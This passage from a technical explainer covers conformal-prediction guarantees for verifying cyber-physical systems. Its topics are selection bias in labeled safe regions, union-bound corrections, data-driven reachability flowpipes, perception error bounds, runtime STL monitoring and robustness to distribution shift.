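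The average miss rate still limits how unevenly the misses can be spread across parameter values. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits from standard inequalities, including Markov's. If the interval misses 5% of the time on average, at most 10% of parameter values can have a miss rate of 50% or more.

### Regions chosen by their own data

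Labeling regions with the same runs that set the margin weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a surrogate predicts the same positive robustness c everywhere in a region, and every successful run has robustness close to c. A failing run has robustness of zero or less, so its error is at least c. With 50 calibration runs, the algorithm labels the region safe if at most one fails.

If 10% of all runs in the region fail, the algorithm still labels it safe about 3.4% of the time, or about ten times in 300 such regions. The theorem allows this because the label and a failing run occur together only 0.34% of the time. But someone who uses the finished map sees only the labels, and one run in ten fails in this region labeled safe, twice the permitted rate.

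How often a region is wrongly labeled depends on how close its failure rate is to the limit. In the same example, a region where 6% of runs fail gets the label 19% of the time, and one where 20% fail gets it about once in 5,000 attempts. With 100 simulations per region, most wrongly labeled regions should therefore be borderline.

Statisticians have studied this effect in other fields, including drug discovery. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis in which researchers looked only at the compounds that conformal prediction had marked as active. More than 30% of those predictions were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%. The 1% rate held across all compounds, but the errors were concentrated among those marked as active.

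Jin and Ren correct for this by recalibrating on only those calibration cases that would have led to the same selection in the new case's place. These cases are still comparable with the new case after the selection, so the ranking argument works again. Angelopoulos and colleagues present the same idea in their textbook. One selection rule that Jin and Ren cover, selecting cases whose lower bound is above some threshold, closely resembles the test for a safe region. However, their procedure would need some adaptation because it selects individual cases, while Deshmukh's algorithm selects whole regions.

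Another remedy is to correct for the number of regions. Suppose an analyst limits the algorithm in advance to 500 regions, counting those it later splits, and wants all 500 guarantees to hold together with 95% confidence. Each guarantee may then fail with a probability of at most 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. With the largest error as the margin, this takes 180 calibration runs per region instead of 59. Because the 95% confidence covers all the guarantees at once, it no longer matters which regions the algorithm picks.

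This kind of correction tends to be conservative. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applied it to regions of a racing car's state space. The measured coverage exceeded the 95% target, and the correction was the likely cause, according to the paper.

The simplest remedy is for the analyst to draw new parameter values from all the safe regions together once the map is finished, simulate them and count the failures. If 59 new runs all succeed, the failure rate in the combined safe area is below 5% with 95% confidence, regardless of how the algorithm chose the regions. With one failure in 100 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7%. For the mountain car, 59 runs would add less than 0.2% to the number of simulations.

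Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare such a test on fresh data with conformal prediction. They stress that a conformal guarantee is valid only if the analyst fixes the error rate before seeing the data, and they point to an earlier paper that instead set it from the number of violations observed. An analyst can correct this by allowing for every number of violations that could have occurred, but the resulting bound is always weaker than the one from fresh data.

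A fresh test certifies the safe area as a whole, not each region in it, and an analyst who repeats the test until it succeeds loses the guarantee. But a fresh test would probably have caught the error in the five-meal pancreas test, where 6.6% of runs failed. At that rate, the chance that 59 new runs all succeed is less than 2%.

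## Can the guarantee cover whole trajectories, running systems and changed conditions?

In the original method, each surrogate predicts the robustness of one requirement, so a designer who changes the requirement has to fit new surrogates. Deshmukh's group later switched to surrogates that predict the system's trajectory, which can be used to compute the robustness of any requirement. The newer methods also allow random noise during a run, and some work while the system is operating or when conditions differ from those in the simulator.

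### Flowpipes from simulations

Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, compute a flowpipe for a system whose equations are unknown. The method has four steps:

1. Simulate the system from random initial states and train a neural network to predict the next state from the current one. Chaining copies of this network gives a surrogate for the whole trajectory.
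2. Use the exhaustive tool NNV to compute a set that contains the surrogate's predictions for every permitted initial state.
3. Run new simulations as calibration data and compute a conformal margin for each state variable at each time step.
4. Widen the set from step 2 by these margins.

The resulting flowpipe contains a new trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε. If the flowpipe doesn't intersect the unsafe region, the new trajectory is safe with at least that probability. The analysis of the surrogate is exhaustive, and only the surrogate's error has a statistical bound. NNV also provides sound bounds on the surrogate's predictions, which the original method requires but can't always obtain.

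A trajectory with n state variables and T time steps needs nT margins, all of which must hold. Hashemi and colleagues use the union bound, under which the chance that at least one margin fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. Each margin may therefore fail with probability at most ε/(nT). Their quadcopter has 12 state variables and 50 time steps, so it needs 600 margins. At ε = 0.01, each may fail at most once in 60,000 runs.

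The number of trajectories needed in the table is calculated from the minimum-sample rule for conformal inference. The times are for ε = 0.01.

| System | Margins | Trajectories used | Trajectories needed | Time for margins | Time for surrogate's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 300 | 40,000 | 29,999 | 2.9 s | 9.8 s |
| Quadcopter | 600 | 40,000 | 59,999 | 3.6 s | 7.4 s |
| Laub-Loomis model | 1,400 | 160,000 | 139,999 | 92 s | 93 s |

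The quadcopter test had too little data for a 99% guarantee, so its margins should have been infinite. If the program used the largest calibration error for each margin, the union bound guarantees only 98.5%. The true coverage may still exceed 99%, because errors at neighbouring time steps tend to occur together and the union bound doesn't account for this. The paper also gives a stricter formula that roughly doubles the minimum amount of data, and none of the three tests meets it at ε = 0.01.

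The Laub-Loomis model is a standard test problem from biochemistry with seven variables. Hashemi and colleagues left out the noise here so that they could compare their flowpipe with one from CORA, which had access to the equations and gives a stronger guarantee. They plotted the two flowpipes together but didn't report their widths or CORA's running time, so the comparison doesn't establish which flowpipe is tighter or which method is faster.

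Exhaustive tools are probably the better choice when the equations are available and there is no noise. The ARCH-COMP tools verified their version of cruise control in seconds, while Hashemi and colleagues took two hours to train the surrogate for theirs. But they added Gaussian noise, which can in principle take any value. No bounded flowpipe could contain every trajectory of such a system, so a probabilistic guarantee is the most any method could offer.

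### Fewer simulations and tighter flowpipes

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh replace the many margins with one. They divide each error in a trajectory by a scale for that variable and time step, then use the largest result as the trajectory's score.

Suppose the scales are 0.5 metres for position and 2 metres per second for speed. A run with errors of 0.4 metres and 1 metre per second has scaled errors of 0.8 and 0.5, so its score is the larger one, 0.8. If the conformal margin for the score is 1.1, the flowpipe extends 0.55 metres in position and 2.2 metres per second in speed beyond the surrogate's set. A bound on the largest scaled error covers all the others, so the method doesn't need the union bound.

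This divides the data requirement by roughly nT. For a quadcopter with 100 time steps and a target of 99.99%, the minimum falls from about 12 million calibration trajectories to 9,999. The 2024 paper gives 24 million for the older method, based on the stricter formula. The test used 20,000 calibration trajectories. When the group simulated 300,000 more, 99.99% of the scores were within the margin.

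The 2024 paper also changed how the surrogate learns. Training usually minimises the average squared error, but the width of the flowpipe depends on the largest errors. A network can do well on average and still make a few very large errors. For a 95% flowpipe, the group therefore adds a trainable number q and gives each score R this penalty:

- 0.95 × (R − q) if R is above q
- 0.05 × (q − R) if R is below q

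One term of the training loss penalises a score above q 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so this term is lowest when 5% of the scores exceed q. A second term penalises q times the sum of the scales, which is proportional to the total width the margins add. On a test system with two variables, this training produced a narrower flowpipe than training on squared error. The flowpipe contained 96.3% of test trajectories, close to the target of 95%.

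A single network that predicts a whole trajectory has to be large, and for large networks NNV can often compute only approximate sets, which are wider than exact ones. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, instead train many small networks, each predicting one segment of the trajectory directly from the initial state. For the 100-step quadcopter, they trained 100 networks, and NNV computed the exact set for each in 1.4 seconds on average.

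The 2025 paper also changes the shape of the margins, using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. Errors in different variables often rise and fall together. If the errors in two variables lie around a diagonal line, reaching up to 1 unit from the centre along the line and up to 0.1 units to either side of it, a rectangle aligned with the diagonal covers them with an area of 0.4, while one aligned with the original axes needs about 2.4. The method also centres the box on the average error instead of on zero.

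The paper shows the narrower quadcopter flowpipe only in plots, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The gain in scale is clearer in the largest test, a car powertrain with 27 state variables and 4,000 time steps. The group used 10,000 calibration trajectories, whereas the union bound would have required about 2.2 million for a 95% guarantee, even without the allowance for changed conditions that this test included.

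### Statistical bounds for perception only

In these flowpipe papers, the statistical bound covers the error for the whole system. When the equations of motion are known, an analyst can limit the statistics to the part that has no usable equations. That part is often a neural network that estimates the system's position from camera images, since no simple formula describes how an image depends on the system's state. Conformal inference bounds the error of the position estimate, and a reachability tool then follows every motion that an error within that bound could cause.

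*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, the 2025 paper with the racing car, uses bounds that depend on the system's state. The method divides the state space into regions with separate margins and searches for a division that keeps the margins small. Suppose the position estimate is accurate to 0.1 metres on a straight and 0.5 metres in a bend. A single bound for the whole track would have to be close to 0.5 metres, and the unnecessary uncertainty on the straights would enlarge the reachable set in every control period.

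This makes the exhaustive part harder. When a reachable set overlaps several regions, the tool has to follow a separate branch for each one, and the branches multiply over time. The method merges some branches, which keeps the computation manageable but makes the sets somewhat larger. Its reachable sets were still tighter than those from earlier conformal bounds.

### Monitoring a system in operation

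If a designer certifies a system at 99%, up to one run in a hundred may still be unsafe. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, try to detect such runs before they fail. They train a neural network to predict the remaining states of a run from the states so far, and they offer two ways to bound its error:

- The direct method computes the robustness of the predicted run and uses calibration data to find how far such predictions overestimate the true robustness. If the predicted robustness is 40 and the margin is 25, the true robustness is at least 15 with probability 1 − ε or more, so the monitor reports that the run will probably meet its requirement. A prediction of 20 would be too low for this conclusion.
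- The indirect method computes a margin for the predicted state at each future time step. It then finds the lowest robustness that any states within those margins could produce.

The direct method gives tighter bounds. The indirect method shows which part of the requirement is at risk and when, and this could help a controller choose a new plan. However, it needs more data because it uses the union bound over time steps.

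In one experiment, on the F-16 ground collision manoeuvre, the monitor observed the first 2.3 seconds of a flight and predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With ε = 0.05 and 5,680 calibration flights, the direct method's margin held in 96 of 100 test flights. Every flight that either method predicted would meet the requirement did so. The indirect method had to cover 200 time steps, which takes at least 3,999 calibration flights. In a second experiment, with a simulated self-driving car, the group had only 200 calibration runs and tested only the direct method.

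Coverage is again marginal, so the monitor could be wrong more than 5% of the time after an unusual start, such as a very steep dive. The guarantee also applies only to a single check at a time the analyst chooses in advance. If the monitor repeats the check a hundred times a second, the probability of at least one error during a flight may be well above 5%.

In their 2024 survey, Lindemann, Zhao, Deshmukh and colleagues advise engineers to combine offline verification with monitoring. The offline check limits how often failures occur, and the monitor can warn of some of the rest.

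### When conditions differ from the simulator

The guarantees described so far assume that deployment and calibration runs come from the same distribution. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extended conformal inference to any new distribution within a stated distance of the old one. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, applied this extension to monitoring, and the 2024 reachability paper applied it to flowpipes. "Robust" here refers to changes in the distribution, not to the robustness of an STL requirement.

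The simplest version uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most r, an event with probability 98% in the simulator has a probability of at least 98% − r in deployment. To guarantee coverage of 1 − ε in deployment, the analyst therefore has to aim for 1 − ε + r in the simulator. With K calibration runs, the margin is the error at the quantile level

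(1 + 1/K)(1 − ε + r).

Suppose K is 1,000, ε is 0.05 and r is 0.03. The level is 1.001 × 0.98, or 0.98098, so the margin is the 981st smallest error. Without a shift, it would be the 951st. If r is 0.05, the level exceeds 1 and no finite margin exists, however many calibration runs there are, because 5% of deployment runs could be of a kind that never occurred in the simulator. The calibration data would give no information about the errors in those runs, which could account for the entire allowed failure probability.

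The 2024 reachability paper tested the correction by adding noise to the simulated systems. The table compares coverage with and without it.

| System | Target | Permitted shift r | Margin, uncorrected | Margin, corrected | Flowpipe, uncorrected | Flowpipe, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 70.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 70% | 0.25 | 49.6% | 80.5% | 100% | 100% |
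| Van der Pol oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 55.7% | 95.9% | 56.5% | 95.9% |

None of the margins met their targets until they were corrected, and then all of them did. The quadcopter's flowpipe contained every test trajectory even without the correction, probably because NNV's approximate sets were already too wide. The oscillator is unstable and NNV computed exact sets for it, so its flowpipe had less excess width to make up for margins that were too small.

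The targets are low because even moderate changes produce a large shift. In the first quadcopter test, raising the standard deviation of the noise by about a third gave an estimated shift of 0.14, nearly three times what a 95% guarantee can tolerate. In the powertrain test from *PCA-DDReach*, an increase of about 10% used up four of the five percentage points available.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar sensitivity with a simulated robot arm that moves a box. They moved the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions and estimated a shift of 0.051 in the direct method's errors. A finite margin existed because they had set ε to 0.2, but there would have been none at ε = 0.05. A 2025 paper, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extends their approach to requirements about space as well as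 time.

Total variation ignores how far the errors move. Suppose all calibration errors lie between 0.30 and 0.31 and every deployment error is 0.02 larger. The two distributions don't overlap, so r is 1, even though adding 0.02 to the margin would cover the shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, also describes a correction based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows for a small change in every error together with an arbitrary change in a small share of them.

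### How to choose the permitted shift

The correction is valid only if the true shift is no larger than r, and the formula does not provide a way to find r. Cauchois and colleagues call estimating the future shift an essential part of their method. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 trajectories under each set of conditions, and the 2024 reachability paper used 300,000. Both could do this because they simulated the deployment conditions too.

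An engineer with 800 real runs would hardly need the correction, because those runs could be the calibration data. Estimating r makes more sense when the real runs come from an earlier product or a similar site and the engineer expects the next change to be no larger.

Sometimes r follows from knowledge of how conditions will change. If a delivery robot's simulator leaves out snow, and snow affects at most 3% of trips, then r is at most 0.03, no matter how badly the robot behaves in snow. This assumes the simulator represents all other trips correctly.

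Zhao and colleagues suggest treating r as a tuning parameter, as engineers often do in robust control, where they design controllers to tolerate modelling errors. The designer then states how much change the guarantee can withstand. For example, a margin calibrated for 99.9% coverage in the simulator still guarantees 95% after any shift of up to 0.049. Calibrating for the higher coverage takes more runs and usually gives a wider interval, but the designer doesn't have to predict the shift.
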